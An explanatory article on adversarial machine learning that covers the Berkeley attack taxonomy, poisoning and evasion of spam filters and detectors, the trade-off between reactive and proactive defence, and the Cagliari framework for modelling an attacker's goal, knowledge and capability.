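# Proactive security evaluation of pattern classifiers and the dispute over who discovered adversarial examples

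## Pattern classifiers in the presence of an attacker

A pattern classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, an intrusion detector sorts network traffic into normal and hostile, and a fingerprint reader sorts fingerprints into those that match a registered user and those that don't. Designers usually collect examples, label each one with its correct class, and use a learning algorithm to derive the sorting rule instead of writing it by hand.

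When a classifier is used for security, some people gain if it fails. Spammers want their mail to reach the inbox, and impostors want to be let in. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a field now called adversarial machine learning have studied what happens when such people try to fool a classifier. A team at the University of Cagliari in Italy developed a general procedure for testing a classifier against an attacker before putting it into use.

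### How a spam filter decides

Spam filtering was the field's standard example. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014), the Cagliari team's fullest account of its procedure, describes a filter based only on which words an email contains, not on their order or meaning. The designer fixes a list of n words. Each word supplies one feature (a measurable property of the input), xᵢ, which equals 1 if the i-th word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting row of ones and zeros is the email's feature vector x.

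The designer then gathers emails, labels each as spam or legitimate, and hands part of the collection to the learning algorithm. This part is the training data. From it the algorithm gives every word a weight wᵢ, positive if the word points towards spam and negative if it points towards legitimate mail. To score a new email, the filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, plus a constant w₀ called the bias:

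g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

The function g is the discriminant function. The filter sends an email to the inbox if the value of g is below a threshold, here zero, and to the spam folder otherwise. If the weights were 2 for "cheap", 1 for "watch" and −1 for "regards", with a bias of −1, an email that contains "cheap" and "watch" but not "regards" would score 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter would block it.

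The designer runs the filter on test data, which are labelled emails left out of training, and counts the mistakes. A false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email in the inbox. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Users mind false positives more, since missing a job offer is worse than having to delete an advertisement. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues evaluated their filters only at thresholds that misplace at most one legitimate email in ten. SpamBayes, a freely available filter that appears often in this literature, has two thresholds and marks emails that fall between them as "unsure".

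### Why old data cannot measure security

A test of this kind is informative about next month's mail only if that mail resembles the mail in the collection. Researchers call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the data a classifier is used on follow the same distribution as the data its designer collected. If p(x, y) is the probability that an email has features x and label y, stationarity means that p(x, y) is the same in the training data, the test data and the user's inbox next month.

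Learning itself leans on the assumption, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, explain. A typical learning algorithm looks for the rule f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The loss ℓ is the price of answering f(x) when the truth is y, ρ measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how heavily complication counts. The designer really cares about errors on future emails, which nobody has yet. Errors on the training emails stand in for them, and they make a fair stand-in only if both kinds of email come from the same source.

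The usual methods of performance evaluation rest on the same assumption. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the collection into k parts, trains the filter on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, repeats this until every part has been used for testing, and averages the results. In bootstrapping, the designer builds as many training and test sets as needed by drawing emails at random from the collection, putting each one back before drawing the next. Both methods guard against one lucky split making a poor filter look good, but they only reshuffle emails that people wrote before the filter existed.

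Suppose that a spammer learns the weights in the example above. She writes "che4p" for "cheap", an example from *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013). A human reader still understands the word, but the feature for "cheap" drops from 1 to 0 and the score from 2 to 0, which is still on the spam side of the threshold. She then signs off with "regards", the score falls to −1, and the email reaches the inbox. The collection contained no email like this one, because nobody had a reason to write it until the filter gave "cheap" a high weight.

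The distribution can be split into two factors, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x | y) describes what emails in each class look like. The spammer has changed only p(x | spam), in the direction where this filter is weakest. The share of spam, p(y = spam), and the distribution of legitimate mail, p(x | legitimate), are the same as before.

Barreno and colleagues formalize the same point as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, which turns training data X into a classifier f. The attacker chooses a procedure A, and the data for the final evaluation come from the distribution A(X, f). Because this distribution depends on f, two rival filters will receive different mail. Cross-validation doesn't account for this, since it estimates a classifier's error on one fixed distribution. Collecting more old emails doesn't help, because it only makes the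 estimate for that fixed distribution more precise.

The filter that does best in ordinary tests may not be the hardest to fool. When Biggio and colleagues compared eight candidate spam filters, all eight did about equally well on unaltered mail, so those results alone gave a designer little reason to choose one over another. When the team simulated a spammer who adds and disguises words, the filters' performance fell at very different rates.

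Data can also change without an attacker, as when the vocabulary of ordinary mail shifts over the months. Researchers call this concept drift. Cross-validation handles both drift and attacks badly, but Biggio and colleagues treat them as separate problems. For drift, the designer wants to know how quickly the classifier recovers after a change, whereas for attacks the aim is to learn which ones to counter before the classifier goes into use.

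The common remedy for drift is to retrain the filter on new mail as it arrives. But Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that this carries a risk, because anyone who sends mail can then influence what the filter learns.

### A vocabulary for attacks

The 2006 paper also gave the field most of its terms. It defines an attack as an attempt to mislead the learning system. Spam that somebody has reworded to get past the filter is an attack in this sense, but ordinary spam is not. The paper classifies attacks along three axes.

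The first axis, influence, is whether the attacker manipulates the training data. A causative attack does, and so changes the classifier itself, while an exploratory attack exploits the classifier as it stands. The second axis is the type of security violation. In an integrity violation, hostile inputs pass as harmless, producing false negatives. An availability violation makes the system useless to the people who rely on it, which for a spam filter mostly means blocking their legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information. For example, an attacker could recover a registered user's biometric trait by submitting queries to a biometric system and observing its responses.

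Specificity is the remaining axis. A targeted attack focuses on one or a few inputs, such as a particular email that the attacker wants to get through or to suppress. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any input from a broad class. Most real cases fall between the two, and from the start Barreno and colleagues described specificity as a continuous spectrum.

The axes vary independently, and in their 2010 paper Barreno and colleagues worked through the combinations with a spam filter. In their causative integrity attack, a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that only registers which words occur. If the filter retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the later advertisement has a good chance of getting through. In the more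 familiar exploratory integrity attack, the spammer rewords the message until the trained filter lets it pass. Their example of an exploratory availability attack is a little strained. The attacker sends out a mass of spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages, holiday replies and complaints. This harms the victim but has little to do with the learned part of the filter, and Barreno and colleagues remark that exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon.

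In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrated a causative availability attack that made SpamBayes useless with control of only 1% of its training messages. In this dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a very long list of ordinary words. The user correctly marks these as spam, and when SpamBayes retrains, it gives every word on the list a higher spam score. It then starts to send legitimate mail, which contains the same words, to the spam folder.

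Huang and colleagues attribute the damage largely to rare words. A few hostile emails can easily shift a rare word's score because the filter has little other evidence about it, but they barely shift the score of a common word, which has already appeared in many legitimate emails. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next day's mail, but several probably will. The spammer's motive is that a user whose filter blocks legitimate mail may well turn it off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through.

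The same authors thought it unrealistic to poison a personal spam filter in any way that requires the user to mark spam as legitimate, since people don't easily make that mistake. Such judgements depend on the application. A network monitor that learns from unlabelled traffic has no user to check the labels, so the attacker can aim to violate integrity as well as availability.

Later writers mostly call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion", according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field. Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting classifier fails, which fits the older term well. Evasion is narrower than the term it replaces. It means changing an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, which covers the reworded spam but not the flood of bounce messages or the theft of private information.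 Spammers mostly use evasion, according to Huang and colleagues, and the later dispute about deep networks is also mainly about evasion.

### The people and the meetings

Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to 2004 and 2005, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and then Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few changes in wording could get spam past simple filters. Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar developed the taxonomy at the University of California, Berkeley. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, the central figures at Cagliari, came from pattern recognition and adopted the Berkeley terms for their own framework. Another group formed around Pavel Laskov at the University of Tübingen, where Nelson had moved by 2011.

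These people met regularly. In 2007, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. The workshop aimed to find out whether different security applications shared the same problems, and to draw the NIPS community's attention to them. Laskov and Richard Lippmann then edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, which included the 2010 version of the Berkeley taxonomy.

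AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, became the regular venue and reached its tenth edition in 2017. By the fourth, held in Chicago in October 2011, the groups had grown close. That year's proceedings include the paper by Huang and colleagues, which developed from a talk Tygar gave at AISec the year before, and *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011), a joint paper from Tübingen and Cagliari.

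Joseph, Laskov, Roli and Tygar organised the workshop *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, from 9 to 14 September 2012. The list of participants has 29 names, including Biggio, Fumera and Lowd. Biggio and Roli later dated the workshop to 2013, which is the year of its publications. In the workshop's manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) still called the subject "an emerging discipline".

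Participants at Dagstuhl wanted a proper definition of security for learning algorithms and benchmarks for assessing it. The Cagliari procedure is an attempt to help designers find out how well a classifier will withstand an attacker before any attack has happened, since they can't learn this from old data.

The manifesto mentions computer vision only in a list of further applications, and mainly with biometrics in mind. Little more than a year after the workshop, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks, the many-layered neural networks that had recently become the main method of image recognition, misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Many researchers took this as the beginning of the subject. Biggio and Roli disagree, and say that work on deep networks rediscovered much that was already well known. Whether they are right depends on what the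 people at these workshops had established before anyone attacked a deep network.

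## Choosing between anticipating attacks and reacting to them

The designer of a spam filter can repair it after spammers get past it (reactive defence) or look for ways past it before it goes into use (proactive defence). Computer-security guidelines traditionally recommend proactive defence, and the Cagliari team based its procedure on that advice. But there is also a good mathematical argument that a defender who reacts sensibly does nearly as well as one who anticipates attacks, and the team came to accept part of it.

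### How a reactive race runs

Roli and colleagues describe the reactive cycle in four steps. The attacker studies the classifier and then devises an attack on it. The designer studies the attack and then develops a countermeasure, usually by retraining the classifier on the new samples or adding features that detect them. For example, if a spammer gets past a filter by misspelling "cheap" as "che4p", the designer retrains the filter on the messages that got through, so that "che4p" enters its dictionary as a sign of spam. The spammer then finds another spelling, and the cycle starts again.

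Retraining works here because the disguised message still consists of words. In the mid-2000s spammers began sending image spam, which put the whole message into an attached picture and left the filter no words to examine. Biggio and Roli date this attack to 2005, while Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, date it to 2006. Both report that spammers sent huge amounts of it in 2006 and 2007.

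Designers computed a signature (a short code derived from the file) for each known spam image and blocked any image with the same signature. They also used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from suspect images, then passed the text to an ordinary spam filter. Spammers responded by adding random noise to their images, which gave each copy a different signature and made the letters unreadable to OCR software. Biggio and Roli point out that the noise looked much like that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spammers' programs.

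Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features, which are simple measurable properties of an image, instead of trying to read the pictures. The aim was to separate spam images from the photographs and plots people attach to legitimate mail. These classifiers were fast and fairly accurate, and the volume of image spam fell.

It isn't clear that the classifiers were the reason. The countermeasures may have put spammers off, but images also took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth, which limited how many a spammer could send. Biggio, Corona and colleagues also consider that spammers could next have imitated the visual features of legitimate images, but this would have meant more colours and elements in each picture, and so larger files that used even more bandwidth.

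### How a designer gets ahead

In the proactive cycle, the designer also acts as the attacker. The designer writes down what the attacker wants and can do, simulates the resulting attack, and measures the damage. If the damage is serious, the designer develops a countermeasure and repeats these steps on the repaired classifier, which may have new weaknesses. The classifier goes into use only after this. With a word-based spam filter, the designer could disguise the highest-weighted words in a set of spam emails, count how many emails now get through, change the filter, and attack it again.

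This way of working goes with security by design, the principle that a system should be secure from the ground up, even if the attacker finds out how it works. Its opposite is security by obscurity, which relies on keeping some details secret. Cryptographers have mostly distrusted obscurity since Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that one should assume the enemy knows the system. Roli and colleagues allow some secrets if the designer can justify them, but they note that researchers often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. That assumption is plainly right for SpamBayes, since anyone can download the program. The emails a particular user trained it on are easier to keep secret.

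A designer can prepare for an attack in advance and still depend on the attacker not knowing something. Biggio and Roli count some forms of secrecy as proactive defences, such as giving unreliable feedback to anyone who probes the classifier.

The main argument for the proactive cycle is that it should slow each step of the reactive race that the attacker and the designer will probably end up in anyway. If the designer has already closed the easy ways past the classifier, the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find another one. The classifier should then stay useful for longer with less human supervision.

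In their 2014 paper on the procedure, Biggio and colleagues assert this benefit but don't measure it. Their spam experiments measure one part of the spammer's effort by showing how accuracy falls as she changes more words. But they don't show how long a real spammer would take to find the right words, or how many more months a hardened filter would last. Designers reacted at every stage of image spam, so its history shows little about how much preparing in advance would have helped.

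### What preparation can cost

Defences against attacks that never come still slow systems down, need maintenance and raise false alarms. Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, point out that attackers drop a technique when a more lucrative one comes along, while defenders rarely drop a defence, because it is often impossible to prove that it is no longer useful. Old defences therefore accumulate, and so do these burdens. Katz and Livshits prefer defences that people can tune to the attacks they observe.

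A more surprising objection is that hardening a classifier can make it more difficult to repair later. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) distinguish between the aims of the two kinds of defence. Proactive defence tries to increase the effort an attacker needs to degrade the classifier. Reactive defence tries to reduce the time the designer needs to notice the attack and fix the classifier. They compare proactive defence to thicker walls around a precious artefact, which keep thieves out for longer, and reactive defence to an alarm, which helps to catch a thief who gets in.

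They worry that defenses built in advance can make successful attacks harder to detect. Suppose that a classifier accepts an input only if it lies very close to the legitimate examples in the training data. An attacker will have trouble producing such an input, but any that she does produce will look almost exactly like legitimate ones. The designer can't easily detect them, and retraining helps little because the two classes overlap. A looser classifier that uses fewer features is easier to evade, but the attacks that evade it are spread over a larger region, and most of them still look different from legitimate data.

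Biggio, Corona and colleagues imagined a next move for image spammers that has the same structure. A spam image that imitates photographs well enough to get past the visual features would take a lot of effort to make, and would also be very hard to tell from a photograph afterwards.

Sethi and colleagues propose hiding the importance of some features from the attacker, so that the designer can detect her attacks and recover from them. This proactive measure is meant to make reaction more effective. However, it depends on a secret, and they repeat Kerckhoffs's warning against relying too heavily on obscurity.

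### A defender who only reacts

The most serious challenge to putting anticipation first came from outside pattern recognition. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009; journal version 2012), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues studied how a company should divide its security spending. They proved that a defender who learns from all past attacks can do almost as well as the best defence anyone could have planned in advance. People who favour proactive security, they write, often treat reactive security as if it meant chasing the latest bug.

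They represent the company's computer system as an attack graph. Each vertex is a state that the attacker can bring about, such as control of the web server. Each edge is a step from one state to another, such as using the web server to get into the database behind it. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting point. Every state has a reward for the attacker, which may be zero, and her payoff is the sum of the rewards along her path.

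The defender has a budget B and divides it among the edges. If the defender spends d(e) on edge e, an attacker who uses that edge must pay d(e)/w(e). The number w(e) is the edge's attack surface, which expresses how hard the edge is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. For an attack a, this gives

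cost(a) = Σ d(e)/w(e), summed over the edges in a

profit(a) = payoff(a) − cost(a)

return on attack = payoff(a)/cost(a)

The defender tries to keep the attacker's profit or return low, in the hope that she will go elsewhere.

The game runs for many rounds. In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division before she picks a path, so the defender can't rely on secrecy. The attacker doesn't have to choose rationally. After the attack, the defender learns which edges the attacker used and the size of their attack surfaces. The defender never learns the rewards, and knows nothing about edges that nobody has attacked yet.

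Under the learning rule, the defender keeps a weight for every edge that has appeared in an attack:

weight(e) = (1/β)^(n(e)/w(e))

Here n(e) is the number of past attacks that used the edge, and β is between 0 and 1. Each edge's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total weight of all edges, so every attack on an edge multiplies its weight and shifts budget to it from the others. A very small β would make the defender overreact to recent attacks, and a β close to 1 would make the defender hardly react. Barth and colleagues set 1/β = 1 + √(2 ln m / t) in round t, where m is the number of edges seen so far, so the defender reacts less strongly to each new attack as the record grows.

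### An example with two paths

In one of their proofs, Barth and colleagues use a graph with two paths, A and B, to the same target, which is worth 1 to the attacker. Each path is a single edge with an attack surface of 1, and the defender's budget is also 1. Suppose the attacker always takes the cheaper path, and takes A if they cost the same.

| Round | Budget on A | Budget on B | Path attacked | Attacker's cost |
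|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.39 | B | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B | 0.40 |

The first two attacks cost the attacker nothing, because the defender doesn't yet know that the paths exist. After that, the defender shifts the budget back and forth between the paths by smaller and smaller amounts. Over 100 rounds the attacker pays about 46.8. A proactive defender who knew about both paths and put half the budget on each would have made her pay 50. Her average profit per attack is therefore about 0.53 against the reactive defender and 0.50 against the proactive one.

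Overreacting would be much worse. If the defender always moved the whole budget to the path attacked last, the attacker could alternate between A and B and always find the next path undefended.

Now suppose that the attacker knows only about path A. The proactive defender, who prepared for a fully informed attacker, still keeps half the budget on B, so the attacker pays 50 over 100 rounds. The reactive defender has never seen an attack on B and keeps the whole budget on A from the second round on, so the attacker pays 99.

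The general theorem compares the rule with every fixed division of the budget, including the one that turns out best once all the attacks are known. For T attacks on a graph with m edges, the attacker's average profit against the rule exceeds her average profit against the best fixed defence by at most

B√(ln m / 2T) + B(ln m + v)/T

where v is the average of 1/w(e) over all edges. In the two-path example, the limit is 0.076 after 100 attacks and 0.006 after 10,000. The actual difference after 100 attacks is 0.032.

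Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for return on attack, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. In the example, the attacker's return after 100 rounds is within 7% of what the best fixed defence would allow, yet their formula guarantees that the return will be within 10% only after about 28,000 attacks.

They also show that no reactive rule can do much better. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose between paths A and B, the defender can't predict the next attack from past ones, and the attacker pays at most half a unit per round on average against any reactive defence. By chance, she will use one path somewhat more often than the other, so a fixed defence that happened to favour that path would do slightly better.

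### Where the result applies

The proactive defender in the theorem knows the whole system, but real designers have to guess, and Barth and colleagues argue that wrong guesses can badly weaken a defense. Suppose a company has ten equally exposed servers and only one holds anything worth stealing. A defender who doesn't know which one can only spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the defender had known. A reactive defender finds out which server matters by seeing where the attacks go.

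Even a defender who knows the rewards can misjudge the attacker's motive. In another of their examples, the defender expects the attacker to maximise profit and spends the whole budget on the more valuable of two targets. This limits her profit to 1 on either path. If she cares about return on attack instead, she takes the undefended path, which costs her nothing and so gives her an infinite return.

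The result depends on several assumptions, and Barth and colleagues state the main ones. One is that no single attack is catastrophic, since the defender learns by being attacked. In the example above, the attacker gets in unopposed twice. That is tolerable if she steals a few credit card numbers, but a reactive defence is useless if she can put the company out of business. The defender must also be able to move the budget around easily, as when a manager reassigns staff from the firewall to the database. Finally, the defender has to notice each attack and find out how it happened.

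The model also assumes that each unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, so the defender can never close a path completely. This makes it harder to apply to a single classifier. Barth and colleagues defend the assumption as a security manager's view, in which many small repairs add up to a smooth increase in the attacker's cost. But a classifier's designer works more closely with individual repairs, and retraining may stop one trick entirely, do nothing about another, or make a third possible.

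The theorem also compares reactive defence with a fixed proactive defence. Barth and colleagues say that their results stay much the same if the proactive defender may change how it divides its budget a set number of times. But a designer who runs the proactive cycle before deployment and then retrains on new attacks is both anticipating and reacting, and the theorem gives no reason to object to this combination.

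### Attacks nobody thought of

The Cagliari team wants designers to react to attacks as well as anticipate them. In a 2014 article subtitled *Design issues and research challenges*, Roli and colleagues call for reactive and proactive security to complement each other. Biggio and Roli go a little further in "Wild Patterns", granting, with a citation to Barth and colleagues, that reaction may be more convenient and effective than a purely proactive approach in some applications. They ask designers to detect new attacks quickly, retrain the classifier often, and have experts check its decisions.

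Biggio and Roli also accept that a designer, however careful, can only simulate attacks that somebody has thought of. They borrow Donald Rumsfeld's terms, calling an attack a known unknown if the designer can describe its form but doesn't know whether or when it will come, and an unknown unknown if it hasn't occurred to anyone. They regard unknown unknowns as the real threat in many security problems. For example, a designer in 2004 could have simulated every possible misspelling and still been unprepared for image spam, which puts the text of the message inside an image.

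This is a problem for reactive defence too, since the first attack of a new kind succeeds against both, but a reactive designer expects this and has arranged to find out when it happens. Biggio and Roli suggest that classifiers should flag inputs unlike anything in the training data and, where necessary, pass them to a person. This would help with some unforeseen attacks, but it wouldn't flag those that closely imitate legitimate data, as in the case that worries Sethi and colleagues.

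Biggio still framed the choice in much the same way in October 2025, when he called for a proactive approach in his keynote *Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security* at the RAID security conference. He wanted organisations to make it part of how they develop and run their models, as a continuing job rather than a check before release. For threats that nobody can foresee, he said more research is needed to make whole systems resilient, because it is hard to secure a model in isolation.

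### When to wait and when to prepare

Reacting to attacks is a reasonable main defence if the system's owner sees them soon after they happen, can change the defence easily, and can tolerate the losses in the meantime. A personal spam filter fits this description well. An advertisement that gets through wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, the reader marks it as spam, and the filter retrains. Some preparation is still worthwhile because retraining can itself be attacked, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed.

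With a fingerprint lock, however, the designer may have nothing to react to. An impostor may need to get in only once, and the system's records will show an ordinary visit by a registered user. Reacting is also difficult when an installed detector is slow or expensive to replace. In these cases the designer has to anticipate attacks, and how well this works depends on how accurately they can describe the attacker.

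## Describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Before simulating an attack, the designer has to describe the attacker more precisely than "a spammer", since one spammer may know every weight in the filter while another can only guess. Biggio and colleagues therefore describe the attacker by what she wants, what she knows about the classifier, and what she can change. Each of these has several entries, which a designer can work through one by one.

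They assume that the attacker acts rationally, so the designer simulates the attack that best serves the attacker's specified goal, given her assumed knowledge and capability. If the designer gets any of these three wrong, the simulation will use the wrong attack.

### Goal

The designer first states, in the Berkeley terms, what kind of violation the attacker seeks and how specific the attack is. A spammer who will advertise to anyone and a thief who wants to unlock one person's phone both seek an integrity violation, but only the thief's attack is targeted.

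These labels alone are not enough to simulate an attack, so Biggio and colleagues express the goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. The spammer may try to maximize the fraction of spam that the filter lets through, while an attacker who queries a biometric system to steal a user's fingerprint may try to minimize the number of queries she needs.

In "Wild Patterns", Biggio and Roli add error specificity to the description of the attacker's goal. An attack is error-generic if any wrong answer will do, as when someone wants a face-recognition system not to recognise her, and error-specific if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, such as being identified as the bank manager. The distinction matters only when a classifier has more than two classes, because a spam filter, for example, can misclassify a spam email in only one way. Some papers on deep networks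 call error-specific attacks "targeted", but Biggio and Roli avoid this usage because the word already had another meaning in the field.

### Knowledge

The 2014 version of the form has five entries for the attacker's knowledge: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, the trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker can get from the classifier. According to Biggio and colleagues, earlier researchers had discussed this knowledge only qualitatively.

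Some kinds of knowledge make others irrelevant to the attacker. In the team's spam example, the spammer knows which words the filter looks for, that it adds up their weights, and what each weight is. Neither the training emails nor feedback from the filter would help her, because she can already compute the score of any email she might write.

Biggio and Roli later condensed the entries into a row of four symbols:

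θ = (D, X, f, w)

Here D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm (including the quantity it minimises in training), and w the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol marks a part the attacker has to estimate. Feedback no longer has its own entry, but the attacker can use it to improve her estimates.

| Attack | θ | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
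| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (grey-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the algorithm, but she must collect her own data |
| Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (grey-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features only |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Estimates of every part |

In the limited-knowledge cases, the attacker can't inspect the target classifier, so she trains a substitute, called a surrogate. She crafts her attack against the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the target. The surrogate-learner case also includes an attacker who knows the target's algorithm but uses a more convenient classifier because optimising an attack directly against the target is too hard.

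Biggio and Roli object to taking "zero knowledge" literally, as some accounts of black-box attacks do. An attacker knows what task the classifier performs, which reveals a good deal about the training data. A network that tells animals apart, for example, must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes will affect the features, because otherwise she can neither alter the classifier's answer nor learn anything from it. Their example is a malware detector that runs a program and monitors its behaviour. Adding code that never runs has no effect on such a detector, so an attacker who tries this will fail until she realises what kind of features it uses. With images she has even less to discover, since the features are the pixels.

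Simulating a perfect-knowledge attack lets the designer estimate the worst damage the classifier could suffer. Biggio and Roli call the result an empirical upper bound. This bound holds only for attackers who can make the same changes to the data, and only if the simulated attack searches well. An attacker with full knowledge but a poor search method may do less damage than one who knows less but searches better.

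### Capability

The designer describes capability by recording what the attacker can alter. This includes her influence, meaning whether she can reach the training data or only the inputs to the trained classifier. It also includes whether the attack changes the class proportions, for example by sending more spam instead of just rewording it, and how many training and test samples of each class she controls.

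The last entry covers which features the attacker can change, and by how much. This depends heavily on the application. Some features are correlated and can't be changed independently, and a malicious input must still work after the changes. To disguise malware, an attacker can insert instructions that never run, but removing existing instructions may break the program. If the detector counts instructions, the designer can represent this constraint by allowing the counts only to increase.

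Biggio and colleagues assume that their spammer has no access to the training data and can't change the share of spam. She can alter every spam email but no legitimate ones, and she can insert or disguise any words, up to n_max per email.

### From the form to an attack

Biggio and Roli combine the three headings in one optimisation problem:

D*ᴄ ∈ arg max A(D′ᴄ, θ), over all D′ᴄ in Φ(Dᴄ)

Dᴄ is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as this week's spam, and D′ᴄ is an altered version of that set. Φ(Dᴄ) represents her capability and contains every altered version she can produce. The function A measures how well an altered version serves her goal, given her knowledge, θ. The attack to simulate, D*ᴄ, is the version in Φ(Dᴄ) with the highest value of A.

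The spammer's objective A is high when the discriminant function g is low, and the set Φ of allowed modifications contains all emails that differ from the original in at most n_max words. In a poisoning attack, the samples are training data, and A measures the errors of the classifier trained on them.

With several classes, the classifier computes a score f_l(x) for each class l and chooses the class with the highest score. If k is the true class, an error-generic attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

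max f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), where the maximum runs over all classes l other than k

An error-generic attacker maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, which becomes positive once a wrong class scores higher than the right one. An error-specific attacker who wants class t maximises f_t(x′) minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that a picture of a detergent bottle scores 5 as detergent, 3 as a cup and 1 as hair spray. The generic attacker starts at 3 − 5 = −2 and will probably push the picture towards "cup". An attacker who needs the answer "hair spray" starts lower, at 1 − 5 = −4, so she may need to change the picture more than the generic attacker does.

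Biggio and Roli limit the changes by capping the distance between x and x′ at d_max and keeping each feature between a lower and an upper bound. The designer can keep a pixel from changing by setting both of its bounds to its current value. This is useful for simulating an attacker who can put a sticker on an object but can't control the background.

### An example: a phishing-page detector

Suppose a browser maker wants to warn users about phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or shop to collect passwords. Its detector adds up the weights of the features a page has, as a spam filter does for words. The weights are 2 for a password field, 2 for a copy of a well-known logo, 3 for a web address less than a month old, 1 for a form that sends its contents to a different site, and −1 for a link to a privacy policy. The detector then adds a bias of −5, and the browser shows a warning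 if the score is zero or more. A typical phishing page has every feature except the privacy link, so it scores 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 3.

The designer might fill in the form like this:

| Entry | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Violation | Integrity: phishing pages should open without a warning |
| Attack specificity | Indiscriminate: any user's password will do |
| Error specificity | None, as there are only two classes |
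| Training data | Unknown, but she doesn't need them |
| Features, decision function, weights | Known, because the detector runs inside the browser and she can take it apart |
| Feedback | Available, but it tells her nothing new |
| Influence | Test data only |
| Class proportions | Unchanged |
| Samples controlled | Every phishing page, no legitimate pages |
| Features she can change | The form's destination and the privacy link |

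The attacker can't remove the password field, because the page exists to collect passwords, and she keeps the logo because fewer people would believe the page without it. Her best attack is therefore to make both changes still available to her. This lowers the score from 3 to 1, but the browser still shows the warning. The detector looks secure even against an attacker who knows everything about it.

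Now suppose that the designer changes only the last entry and allows the attacker to put her page on somebody else's website. This is realistic because Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, which are ready-made tools that break into vulnerable legitimate websites and hide phishing pages there. An established site has an old address, so the move alone lowers the score from 3 to 0. Adding the privacy link lowers it to −1, and the page opens without a warning. The simulated attack now begins with a break-in, and the detector fails on every typical phishing page.

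Changing what the attacker knows has a different effect. If the weights are secret but she can open her own pages in the browser, she has to experiment. With three features, there are eight versions of the page, and she can try them all in a few minutes. With 30 features, there would be more than a billion. The designer would then have to simulate a search with limited attempts, and the result would depend on how many the attacker could make before somebody noticed.

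### Earlier frameworks

Laskov and Kloft (2009) had already described much of this in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, presented at the AISec workshop. In their framework, the analyst formally describes the learning system and the attacker's constraints, finds the best attack under those constraints, and puts an upper bound on the harm it can do. Kloft and Laskov (2010) set the framework out in four steps in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The first includes the attacker's goal, what she knows about the algorithm and its internal state, and which data she can manipulate. The second covers limits such as the share of traffic under her control. In the third, the analyst finds the best attack, and in the fourth calculates or bounds what the attacker gains from it.

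They applied it to a simple detector of unusual network traffic. The detector computes the centre of n harmless examples and raises an alarm about anything farther than r from it. It keeps learning, so each new input it accepts pulls the centre slightly towards that input. The attacker can add inputs but can't edit or delete existing ones. To get a hostile input accepted, she sends harmless-looking inputs that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of the hostile one, until the centre has moved far enough.

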